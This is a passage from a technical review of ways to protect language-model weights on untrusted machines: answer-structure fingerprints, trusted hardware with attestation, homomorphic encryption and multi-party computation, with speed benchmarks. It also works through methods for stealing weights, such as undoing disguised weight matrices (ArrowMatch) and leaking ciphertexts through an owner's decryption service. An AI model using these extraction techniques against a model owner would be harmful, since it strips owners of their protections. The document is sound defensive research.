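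*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, a fingerprint planted in the structure of ordinary answers. The owner picks a subject, such as school mathematics, and a few secret sentence structures for stating a conclusion. PROSE compares the relations between ideas and ignores the wording, so "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" count as the same structure.

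To plant the fingerprint, Sun and colleagues had another model write answers that ended with these structures, and discarded any that didn't. They then fine-tuned the protected model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary ones. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions and counts the conclusions with a secret structure. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 22 by assuming that an unmarked model might match about 3% of the time, then adding a margin to keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 in 1,000.

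PROSE identified the marked models in all 57 tests (three models under 19 conditions each) and flagged none of the three unmarked originals. Three models are a small test for false alarms, and Sun and colleagues had also used them to set the threshold. PROSE also spreads to models that learn from the marked model's answers. When Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 such answers, only 50 of them about mathematics, it used a secret structure in 57 of 100 conclusions. This helps an owner catch imitators, but it also means that a match does not prove that the suspect model contains the owner's weights.

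### False accusations

A dishonest company could question a rival's model, pick out some odd answers and claim to have planted those question-and-answer pairs. Cheng et al. and Nasery et al. both propose preventing this with a technique from an earlier method, Chain & Hash. The owner feeds the questions and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number that nobody can predict without the key. That number determines the answers. Someone who starts with a rival's existing answers would have to find a key that happens to produce them.

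Nasery and colleagues call such false claims computationally infeasible, but this depends on the number of pairs. With three candidate answers for each of ten questions, about one key in 59,000 would fit by chance, and a computer could find one almost immediately. With 100 questions, about one key in 5 × 10⁴⁷ would fit. False claims are also infeasible only if the accuser cannot drop the questions that do not fit. An owner could rule this out by registering a hash of the whole list before releasing the model.

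Natural fingerprints that depend on a test text can be manipulated in another way. Zhang and colleagues attacked HuRef, an earlier method, by searching for a text that made two unrelated models look alike. They raised the similarity between Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 from 28% to 95% without changing either model. SELF uses no test text, so this attack does not work on it. But the objection in *iSeal* still applies, because a small distance shows only that two models are related. The owner needs other evidence, such as dated training records, to show which came first.

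Testers might also lie. A tester who knew both a question and its answer could report a violation without questioning the host. Cheng and colleagues would give testers only the questions, so a tester would have to guess the answer to frame a host. The platform still holds the answers and the permission records, however, so hosts have to trust it or insist on a design that divides the platform's powers.

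### Pairs that work only once

Using a pair as proof reveals it to the accused host, which can then block the question. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that each pair works only once. An owner who asks 100 secret questions a month would use up 1,024 pairs in ten months, but 24,576 pairs would last 20 years. Cheng and colleagues say that finding a way to prove ownership without revealing the pair is an important open problem. PROSE partly avoids this problem because the owner can write new questions for every check. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a host that observed enough checks might work out the secret structures and filter them.

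Hosts can also find pairs by comparing their copies. If each copy contains different pairs, a secret question produces a strange answer from one copy and normal answers from the rest. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each pair to a random selection of copies. In their simulation, each copy had about a 24% chance of receiving any given pair, so three cooperating hosts would share about 29 of 2,048 pairs. All three copies would give the same answer to those questions, so the hosts would see nothing suspicious. The number of pairs needed grows very quickly with the number of cooperating hosts, but so does the computation needed to cheat, because the hosts must run several models to answer each question.

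### Hosts that testers cannot reach

Probing works only if testers can query the model. They may be unable to query one that a company runs for its own staff or that a person runs at home, and these are often the users who care most about keeping a model on their own premises. SELF, a method from Zhang and colleagues, partly solves this problem because it works on models that have no public service. But the investigator needs temporary access to the suspect's weights, so somebody must first have grounds for suspicion and the legal power to demand access.

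Detection also comes too late for some harms, so Cheng and colleagues suggest combining OML 1.0 with safety training that is hard to undo. Without such training, the owner depends on deterrence. A penalty may deter a company with a deposit and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter an anonymous person who got the weights from someone else and never signed the licence.

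## The case for trusted hardware: let the chip keep the secret

A TEE is meant to keep usable weights away from the host, so that the owner has no leaked copies to trace. Companies that build on TEEs say a full-size model can run at close to normal speed while the hardware hides the weights and the users' questions from whoever operates the machine. The industry calls this confidential computing.

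The owner wants to protect the weights, and the user wants to protect the data. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the company running the machine may fear that the owner's software is malicious. NVIDIA, whose chips run many of the largest models, proposes keeping the model encrypted until the hardware shows that it is running approved software in a protected area. NVIDIA says the model is then "never exposed in plaintext to the host".

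The GPU is inside the protected area and works with the original weights, unlike in the partitioned schemes described earlier. The owner therefore does not depend on obfuscation that an attacker might undo.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's diagnostic model on its own servers. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital, which can store them on an ordinary disk. It also supplies a loader, a program that decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hospital can read the loader's code, so the loader must contain no secrets.

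The steps below follow NVIDIA's account and *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. Step 7 adds the permission token from the simple lock described earlier.

1. **Measurement.** As the loader starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single instruction.
2. **Attestation.** The loader creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. The hardware puts the hash and the public key into a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
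3. **Verification.** The owner's key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with those of approved programs.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the loader's public key and sends it.
5. **Decryption.** The loader opens the weights inside protected memory.
6. **Question.** A doctor's computer checks the attestation too, then encrypts the question so that only the loader can read it.
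7. **Permission.** The loader checks that the owner has issued a valid token for this question.
8. **Answer.** The model runs, and the loader encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

The first five steps usually happen only once, when the system starts, so they do not delay each question.

The key server encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the attestation, so only the loader that produced the attestation can read it. Without the public key, the hospital could run the approved loader, pass its genuine attestation to the key server and have the decryption key sent to another program.

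The permission check in step 7 can be an ordinary "if" statement, which an engineer could easily delete from an unprotected program. Here, if the engineer deletes it before the loader starts, the hash changes and the key server does not release the key. Once the loader is running, the hardware prevents the engineer from altering the loader's memory. The owner therefore does not need to entangle the check with the model's arithmetic, as long as the TEE is secure.

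### From small enclaves to whole machines and GPUs

Early TEEs protected a single program. Intel's version, SGX, was hard to develop for, worked with only some software and slowed programs down, according to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the keys from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. An owner can run ordinary AI software inside without rewriting it.

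The larger protected area also gives attackers more to exploit, because it contains an entire operating system. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines, can use a standard command to enter a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there. To prevent this, they measure the AI program as well as the virtual machine, give the decryption key only to that program and disable the tools that copy its memory.

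Protecting the main processor is not enough for a large model, because the GPU performs most of the computation. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. In this mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the machine from accessing its protected memory and produces its own attestation. The GPU must be paired with a processor that also supports confidential computing.

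To check the GPU, software inside the virtual machine sends it a random number. The GPU includes the number in its signed report, so the host cannot reuse an old report. The software then checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and that the GPU's firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and driver match NVIDIA's reference values.

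The processor and GPU also agree on a shared encryption key. To send weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU collects them and decrypts them inside its own protected area, so someone watching the link sees only encrypted data.

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The Blackwell generation can encrypt these connections among up to eight GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first confidential computing platform to cover a whole rack.

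In their 2024 paper on OML, Cheng and colleagues said that only TEEs on ordinary processors were commercially available. Cloud companies were still preparing to offer confidential H100s. Confidential H100s are now available to rent, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one from Google Cloud for the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. NVIDIA now supports confidential computing on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and offers a "bare-metal" version for owners who want to run their models on dedicated servers without virtual machines.

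Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, already use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary models on customers' premises, and Deepgram protects its speech models in a similar way. Customers need supported chips, so confidential GPUs do not help someone who wants to run a protected model on an ordinary laptop.

### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights. Protection reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by about 3% on eight B200 GPUs and by 1.5% on four. These figures are for questions of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens, with 32 requests running at once.

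NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar results for the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Its headline figure of 98% of normal performance is close to the best case, since the loss ranged from 1% to 7.5%. Tests on older Hopper chips found much larger losses:

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% |
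| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 35–63%, as reported |

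Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the table uses the normal speed. In the test by Schambach and colleagues, the overhead was largest when the model handled one request at a time and smallest when it handled 64.

Asad and Grunseid traced the cost to communication. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost the same speed, but the processor must send the GPU an encrypted command for each piece of work. Encryption raises the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test with standard software, the model needed about 185 commands to produce the next token for each of eight requests:

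> 185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This is close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. Each step had previously taken 4.51 milliseconds, so throughput fell by a third.

Sending many commands as one bundle reduces the slowdown. In a simulated model, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while the processor collects each new token. Asad and Grunseid changed the software so that the GPU could keep working in the meantime.

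These fixes reportedly reduce the loss on a single GPU from 35–39% to under 1%. This comparison is too favourable, because the first figure comes from a model with 8 billion weights and the second from one with 72 billion. A larger model spends longer on each step, so a fixed delay matters less. The larger model also lost up to 6.5% with some combinations of question and answer length. But in a separate test, the fixes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

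Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows their connections by 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing a question than while writing each token of the answer. In one series of tests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens, but about 1% with answers of 2,048 tokens. Training involves more communication and took 11% to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third, which used less precise numbers to speed up the arithmetic.

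Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which builds confidential systems, and NVIDIA sells the chips. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, have less obvious reason to favour the technology, but they did not trace the cause of the delay, so it is unclear from their results how much of the difference comes from older chips and how much from software. On current hardware, an owner who tunes the software can expect to lose a few per cent, while one who installs standard software may lose a third. Even the larger loss is well below that of Amulet, the partitioned scheme discussed earlier.

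The Blackwell benchmark leaves out the time needed to start and verify a confidential virtual machine. Loading weights is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, the 16 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B would take about five seconds to load instead of a third of a second. The delay matters little for a model that stays loaded all day, but more for a service that often switches between models.

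### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The design that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025 can protect the weights and architecture, the users' questions and answers, or both. It assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the network and the disks that store the encrypted model. It also assumes that the owner, the user and the host may each try to steal the others' secrets.

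Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) connects the design to a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND defined five security levels and strongly recommended confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand attackers as capable as nation-states.

The design centres on a small loader that works with many different models. Because the loader rarely needs to change, outside experts have a better chance of checking it thoroughly. The owner, the host and ideally the user should all be able to inspect its source code. But whoever compiles that code into a working program could secretly add instructions that leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the same source code and get an identical program.

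The location of the key server also affects how well the system protects the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three options:

- **The owner's cloud account** is the most convenient place, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could also bypass the rules.
- **The owner's own machine** keeps the keys away from the cloud company. The owner must then build a secure key server and check attestations correctly, which is difficult.
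- **The TEE itself** can generate and hold the key so that it never leaves. RAND's top two levels effectively require this, but it is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

The owner must also keep the list of approved programs up to date. Suppose an old loader has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory. Its attestation is still genuine, so a key server that still has it on the list will release the key, and the attacker can use the flaw to steal the weights.

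Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a more limited version the company was developing for its own servers. Many AI chips did not fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic planned to put the loader in a separate virtual machine and connect it to an ordinary chip. The loader would run only programs that several engineers had reviewed and Anthropic's build server had signed. A security chip called a trusted platform module would measure the software as the machine started.

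This version would protect the weights from an intruder in other parts of Anthropic's system, but not from a dishonest host. Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and hypervisors until it could close this gap. It described the work as early research and did not promise a product. One possible addition was a loader that would run the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that checks requests for danger. The signature would work much like a permission token, but would depend on what the user asked.

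### Who the owner and the user must trust

Confidential computing reduces the need to trust the host's administrators, but both the owner and the user must trust several other parties:

| Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPU | A design flaw exposes protected memory, or a stolen signing key allows an attacker to forge attestations |
| Authors of the firmware and drivers | A bug or hidden function gives the host access |
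| Attestation service and suppliers of reference values | The service approves an unsafe machine or altered software |
| Operator of the key server | The server gives the decryption key to the wrong program |
| Authors and builders of the loaded program, including its operating system and libraries | The program leaks the weights or the user's data |
| Whoever has physical control of the machine | Someone tampers with the chips or the connections between them |

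One company may fill several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the GPU, writes its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs a service that checks attestations against them. A valid attestation from NVIDIA therefore does not protect against a dishonest or compromised NVIDIA.

An attestation identifies the running program to the user but does not show that the program is safe. A hospital that receives the correct hash learns little unless it, or an expert it trusts, has inspected the source code and reproduced the build. The user's data must also stay encrypted until it reaches the TEE. In some systems the service provider decrypts each question before then, so the provider can read the user's data even though the owner's weights remain protected.

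A TEE also cannot prevent a customer from training an imitation on a model's answers. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) excludes this from the attacks its confidential system is meant to stop, along with bugs in the protected program and some attacks that infer secrets from timing.

Experts disagree about whether the owner must trust whoever physically controls the machine. Schambach and colleagues assume that their system can withstand an attacker who probes its memory. Asad and colleagues say that the physical host must be trusted, because researchers have already defeated current TEEs through physical access. In a cloud data centre, the host is a company with contracts and a reputation to protect, but on a customer's premises it is the customer, whom the owner wants to stop from copying the weights.

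## The case for cryptography: compute without ever decrypting

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the model's owner does not have to trust whoever controls the machine, because the machine never decrypts the weights. A host who opens the case, copies the memory and reads every instruction will find the weights only in encrypted form.

Supporters argue that this approach offers stronger security than obfuscation or trusted hardware. It relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard, rather than on an honest chip maker or a secret method. One of these problems, learning with errors, is to find a list of secret numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but the methods are public and cryptographers have looked for weaknesses for years. FHE systems usually aim for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would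 take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Cheng and colleagues call cryptography the "gold standard in security" but consider it largely impractical for AI. Researchers have since run an eight-billion-weight language model on short encrypted questions in under half a minute, but their method does not protect the weights.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

A toy example shows how a computer can calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose the secret key is 7. To encrypt a message, the sender multiplies it by 100, picks a random number *a* and a small random error, and calculates

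> *b* = 7 × *a* + 100 × message + error

The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (*a*, *b*). If *a* is 12 and the error is 1, the message 2 becomes (12, 285). If *a* is 30 and the error is 2, the message 3 becomes (30, 512). Anyone can add the two pairs to get (42, 797) without knowing the key. The key holder then calculates 797 − 42 × 7 = 503, divides by 100 and rounds to get 5, the sum of the messages.

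A computer can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. Suppose a model has the weights 3 and 4. Multiplying the first pair by 3 and the second by 4, then adding the results, gives (156, 2,903). This decrypts to 1,811, which rounds to 18, the correct value of 3 × 2 + 4 × 3. A neural network consists largely of weighted sums like this one.

The toy scheme is not secure, because anyone who guessed one message could work out the key. Real schemes use a much longer secret and keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large number. The small errors then make the equations hard to solve.

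These errors, which cryptographers call noise, also limit how much a computer can calculate. Multiplying (12, 285) by 60 multiplies the error by 60 as well. The result decrypts to 12,060, which rounds to 121 instead of 120.

Most FHE systems for AI use the CKKS scheme, which treats noise as a small inaccuracy in the answer. A typical CKKS ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers and allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, counted in levels. When the levels run out, the computer refreshes the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which uses an encrypted copy of the key to carry out the steps of decryption while keeping the numbers encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext of the same numbers with its levels restored.

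Bootstrapping is slow. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates text with Llama-3-8B under FHE. The paper estimates that each of the model's 32 layers takes 3.02 seconds per token on a GPU, including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping.

### Replacing functions with polynomials

CKKS can add and multiply numbers and move them around within a ciphertext, but it cannot directly calculate other functions. Neural networks need functions such as softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. An FHE system has to approximate such functions with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication.

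A polynomial is a good substitute only over a limited range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is close to the exponential function when *x* is 0.5 (1.625 compared with 1.649), but much too low when *x* is 5 (18.5 compared with 148.4). Covering a wider range requires higher powers of *x*, which use up more levels.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in THEMIS, a system that runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*). They recorded the inputs to each function while the model processed sample texts, and widened the observed range by a safety margin. They then looked for the simplest polynomial that approximated the function to within a chosen error over that range.

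For softmax, THEMIS first shrinks the scores to a narrow range and later reverses this by squaring the resulting shares. Suppose the halved scores give shares of 25% and 75%. Their squares are 0.0625 and 0.5625, and dividing each by the total gives 10% and 90%, the correct shares for the original scores. Most layers need two rounds of squaring, and the last needs five. THEMIS replaces the division with another polynomial.

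These substitutions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. Fan and colleagues measured this without encryption and on only eight short passages. They left the encrypted model's perplexity blank, but reported that three encrypted runs on one prompt all predicted the expected next token. Yu and colleagues used different approximations and found no change in perplexity on a similar test.

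### Functional encryption and multi-party computation

FHE produces an encrypted answer that somebody with the key has to decrypt. Functional encryption instead lets the host decrypt the result of one particular function while learning nothing else about the data. In the version Cheng and colleagues describe, that function is the model. The owner encrypts the user's question and returns it as a permission token, and the host's file turns the token directly into a readable answer.

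Cheng and colleagues say that functional encryption would hide the entire model. FHE hides the weights but not the architecture, because the host must know which operations to carry out. But the standard definition of functional encryption protects only the data, so hiding the model requires a stronger version. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that functional encryption works for only a few specific functions and does not scale to large models.

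Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Yang, Liu and Yao (2026), in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, give a method for two parties. Suppose the user's input is 5 and the owner's weight is 4:

1. Before asking the question, the user picks a random number, 8, and sends it to the owner in encrypted form.
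2. The owner multiplies the encrypted 8 by 4, subtracts a random number of its own, 11, and sends back the result. The user decrypts it and gets 21.
3. To ask the question, the user sends 5 − 8 = −3.
4. The owner calculates −3 × 4 + 11 = −1.

The two results, 21 and −1, add up to 20, which is 5 × 4. The random numbers prevent the owner from working out the 5 and the user from working out the 4. The parties can keep their results separate, use them as inputs to the next layer, and combine them only at the end.

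*HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that some systems aim to protect both the user's input and the owner's model, provided both parties follow the rules. According to Yu and colleagues, these systems either exchange a lot of data or need a third party that will not collude with the others. They also make the user's computer do more of the work. In the two-party version, the weights stay on the owner's machine, and the owner must take part in every calculation. This makes a closed service more private but does not help an owner who wants to hand the model to a host.

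### Publishing encrypted weights

FHE can protect a model on someone else's machine if the owner encrypts the weights. The OML design by Cheng and colleagues does this in five steps:

1. The owner creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting.
2. The owner rewrites the model as additions and multiplications, encrypts the weights, and publishes them with the architecture and the public key.
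3. The host encrypts a question with the public key and runs the model, which produces an encrypted answer.
4. The host sends the encrypted answer to the owner with a permission token for that question.
5. If the token is valid, the owner decrypts the answer and returns it.

The host cannot delete the permission check, because the owner runs it on the owner's machine. The host still does the heavy computation, but it depends on the owner to decrypt every answer, so the owner sees at least the answers.

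The owner also needs to know what it is decrypting. A host could buy a token for a harmless question, then send one of the published ciphertexts containing the weights instead of the answer. Adding an encrypted zero would disguise it. With 32,768 numbers in each ciphertext, about 244,000 requests could reveal all eight billion weights of a model like Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues list a "usage proof" as an optional part of the design. The owner would need either proof that the ciphertext is the model's answer to the permitted question or strict limits on what the owner returns.

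Decrypted answers can also reveal the secret key. In the toy example, an owner who returned 503 instead of rounding it to 5 would expose the key, because (797 − 503) ÷ 42 = 7. CKKS has a similar weakness because its decrypted answers still contain some of the noise, so the owner has to add fresh random noise to each answer before returning it.

### Most systems protect the user's question

Most published systems that run language models under FHE encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable. The user keeps the key, so the server can read neither the question nor the answer. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and state that THEMIS does not protect them. The server also holds readable weights in Peng, Liu and colleagues' *FIONA* (2026). *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement for private use of language models.

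This arrangement helps a user who does not trust the company running the model, but not an owner who does not trust the host. If the hospital in the earlier example ran THEMIS on its own server, it could copy the weights. Yu and colleagues aim to hide the weights from users, but only by keeping them on the server, which works if the owner runs it, as in a closed service.

The user's privacy has limits too. *Cerium* (2025), which describes another system with readable weights, notes that the server can still see the length of the question and the number of tokens in the answer. FHE also does not prove that the server calculated correctly, and like a TEE, it cannot stop the user from training an imitation on the model's answers.

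*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights as the other common arrangement. It suits an owner who rents computers from a company it does not trust. But a standard FHE scheme can combine encrypted weights with encrypted questions only if both use the same key. An owner who holds that key can read any encrypted question it obtains, and a user who holds it can decrypt the weights. Some schemes avoid this by dividing the key, but then several parties must cooperate to decrypt each answer.

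### A genomic model with private data but exposed weights

Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, gave up the model's secrecy to keep the data private. They used DNAGPT, a DNA-analysis model with 100 million weights. A genome can identify a person and, unlike a password, cannot be replaced after a leak.

In this design, the server does the additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Whenever the model needs softmax or a similar function, the server sends the encrypted numbers to the data owner, whose computer decrypts them, calculates the function exactly and encrypts the result. This avoids polynomial approximations, and the fresh encryption restores the levels without bootstrapping. The design needed less than 11 gigabytes of memory, while a version without the data owner's help needed more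 than the 80 available.

The disadvantage is that the data owner sees many of the numbers inside the model. For example, one part of each layer multiplies 768 inputs by secret weights, and the data owner sees both the inputs and the results. Each token provides one equation for the weights behind each result. A question has 103 tokens, so about eight varied questions should provide enough equations to solve for all the weights in that part. Galanopoulos and colleagues accept this and write that "model confidentiality is not claimed".

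They ran the complete model on one encrypted DNA sequence. The run took 6,683 seconds, almost two hours, and gave the same classification as the unencrypted model. This shows that the calculation is possible, but a single sequence is little evidence of how reliably it works.

### Why encrypted weights cost more

Multiplying a ciphertext by a readable weight is fairly simple. In the toy example, the computer multiplies each number in the pair by the weight. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes four multiplications and produces three numbers:

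> (12, 285) × (30, 512) → (360, 14,694, 145,920)

To decrypt this, the key holder calculates 145,920 − 7 × 14,694 + 49 × 360 = 60,702. Both messages had been multiplied by 100, so the key holder divides by 10,000 and rounds to get 6. The error is now about 7 on the original scale of 100, compared with 1 and 2 before.

Ciphertexts would get longer with each multiplication done this way, so the computer has to perform an extra step, called relinearisation, to reduce the three numbers to two. Yang and colleagues say that this step and the faster growth of noise make multiplying two ciphertexts much more computationally demanding.

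THEMIS performs both kinds of multiplication, so it gives a rough idea of the difference. In one layer, it took 5.32 seconds to do about 28 billion multiplications of encrypted data by readable weights. The attention step, which multiplies encrypted numbers by each other, took 0.80 seconds for about 134 million multiplications, or about 30 times as long for each one. The gap might be smaller for encrypted weights, because weight matrices are larger and GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently.

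Readable weights also allow shortcuts. Peng and colleagues changed groups of weights to 1, 0 or −1, so that the server could add, skip or subtract ciphertexts instead of multiplying them. For a sum of 64 ciphertexts, this cut the time from 14.16 to 0.96 milliseconds. Three complete models ran 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast and lost less than 1% of their accuracy. A server with encrypted weights cannot use this shortcut because it cannot tell which weights are zero.

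Encrypted weights also take up more space. Yu and colleagues report that the weights of Llama-3-8B need hundreds of gigabytes in the format CKKS uses, even before encryption. Encrypting them would roughly double this, because a ciphertext has two parts and an unencrypted weight in this format has one.

### How fast the current systems are

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. THEMIS performs only the first stage. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides FHE calculations among several GPUs, and its test of Llama-3-8B also covers only the first stage. Cachemir is designed for the second stage and saves time by storing encrypted results from earlier tokens. All the systems in the table use readable weights.

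| Source | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | Process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | Process 128 private and two public tokens with Llama-3-8B | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | Same | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Same | 21.6 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | One A100 | Generate one token with Llama-3-8B | About 97 seconds |
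| Galanopoulos and colleagues | One accelerator | Classify a 103-token DNA sequence with DNAGPT | 6,683 seconds |

TurboFHE ran only about four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one. Some steps, including many of the bootstraps, must run one after another, and splitting the work further adds communication between the GPUs. You et al. also cite a time of 20 seconds for Sylph, an earlier system designed for several GPUs.

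Yu and colleagues estimated the figure for Cachemir by adding up the times of separate parts, assuming a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. At 97 seconds each, the remaining 448 tokens would take about 12 hours.

A GPU's memory speed gives a rough estimate of how long the same work takes without encryption. To generate a token, the GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B's weights, which takes about 8 milliseconds on an A100 and 5 on an H100. Processing a short prompt takes a similar time, because the GPU can handle all the prompt's tokens together. By this measure, Cachemir is about 12,000 times slower than an unencrypted model. On one H100, TurboFHE is about 20,000 times slower and THEMIS about 77,000 times. The true ratios are somewhat lower, because ordinary software doesn't use the memory's full speed.

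All three figures fall within Cheng and colleagues' estimate that FHE makes a model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Encrypting the weights would increase the slowdown. If Cachemir's multiplications by weights took 30 times as long, as the comparison within THEMIS suggests they might, each token would take about 12 minutes instead of a minute and a half. That would be more than 90,000 times slower than the unencrypted model, not counting any extra bootstrapping.

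FHE is getting faster, however. In 2025, the THOR paper reported that BERT-Base, a small language model, took 602 seconds on one A100. You et al. ran THOR's method on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds. Cachemir would need about three more speedups of that size to match the speed of an unencrypted model, and its weights would still be readable.

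## Can disguised weights be recovered?

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly rebuilt working models from the disguised weights that partitioned inference leaves on the GPU, where the host can read them. They exploited patterns that the disguises left in the numbers, without breaking into the TEE.

Most of these attacks concern an owner who fine-tunes a public base model on private data and ships the result with its weights disguised. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the host already has a rough copy of the model it wants to steal. The owner's secret is the small difference between the two sets of weights, which makes the model good at its task.

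### Matching columns by direction

ArrowMatch, which Pengli Wang and colleagues published in *Game of Arrows* (2025), defeats schemes that only scale and reorder the columns of a weight matrix. It treats each column as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and reordering changes its position, but neither changes its direction.

In the earlier example, the TEE turned the secret weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] into [[10, 2], [20, 6]]. Suppose the public base model has the weights [[1.1, 1.9], [2.9, 4.1]]. When a column has only two numbers, dividing the second by the first gives its direction:

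| Column | Second number ÷ first |
|---|---|
| Base model, first column (1.1, 2.9) | 2.6 |
| Base model, second column (1.9, 4.1) | 2.2 |
| Disguised, first column (10, 20) | 2 |
| Disguised, second column (2, 6) | 3 |

The disguised column (2, 6) is closest to the base model's first column, and (10, 20) is closest to its second, so the host swaps them back. It can then estimate the scaling by comparing lengths. The column (2, 6) is 2.04 times as long as its match in the base model, and (10, 20) is 4.95 times as long as its match. Dividing by these factors gives [[0.98, 2.02], [2.94, 4.04]], which is much closer to the secret weights than the base model was. The columns' directions are exactly right, but their lengths are slightly off. ArrowMatch corrects the lengths by training on questions that the protected model has answered.

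Real columns contain hundreds of numbers. This helps the attacker, because two unrelated columns of that length almost never point in nearly the same direction.

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a defence. Before shuffling the columns, the TEE changes each one as follows:

> disguised column = *p* × original column + *q* × *v*

The numbers *p* and *q* differ for each column, but the mask *v* is the same for every column in the layer. Adding *v* changes the arrows' directions. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who ignored the disguised weights.

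### Removing the shared mask

ArrowCloak's weakness is that all the columns share one mask. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) describes ArrowRevelio, an attack that finds the mask's direction and removes it.

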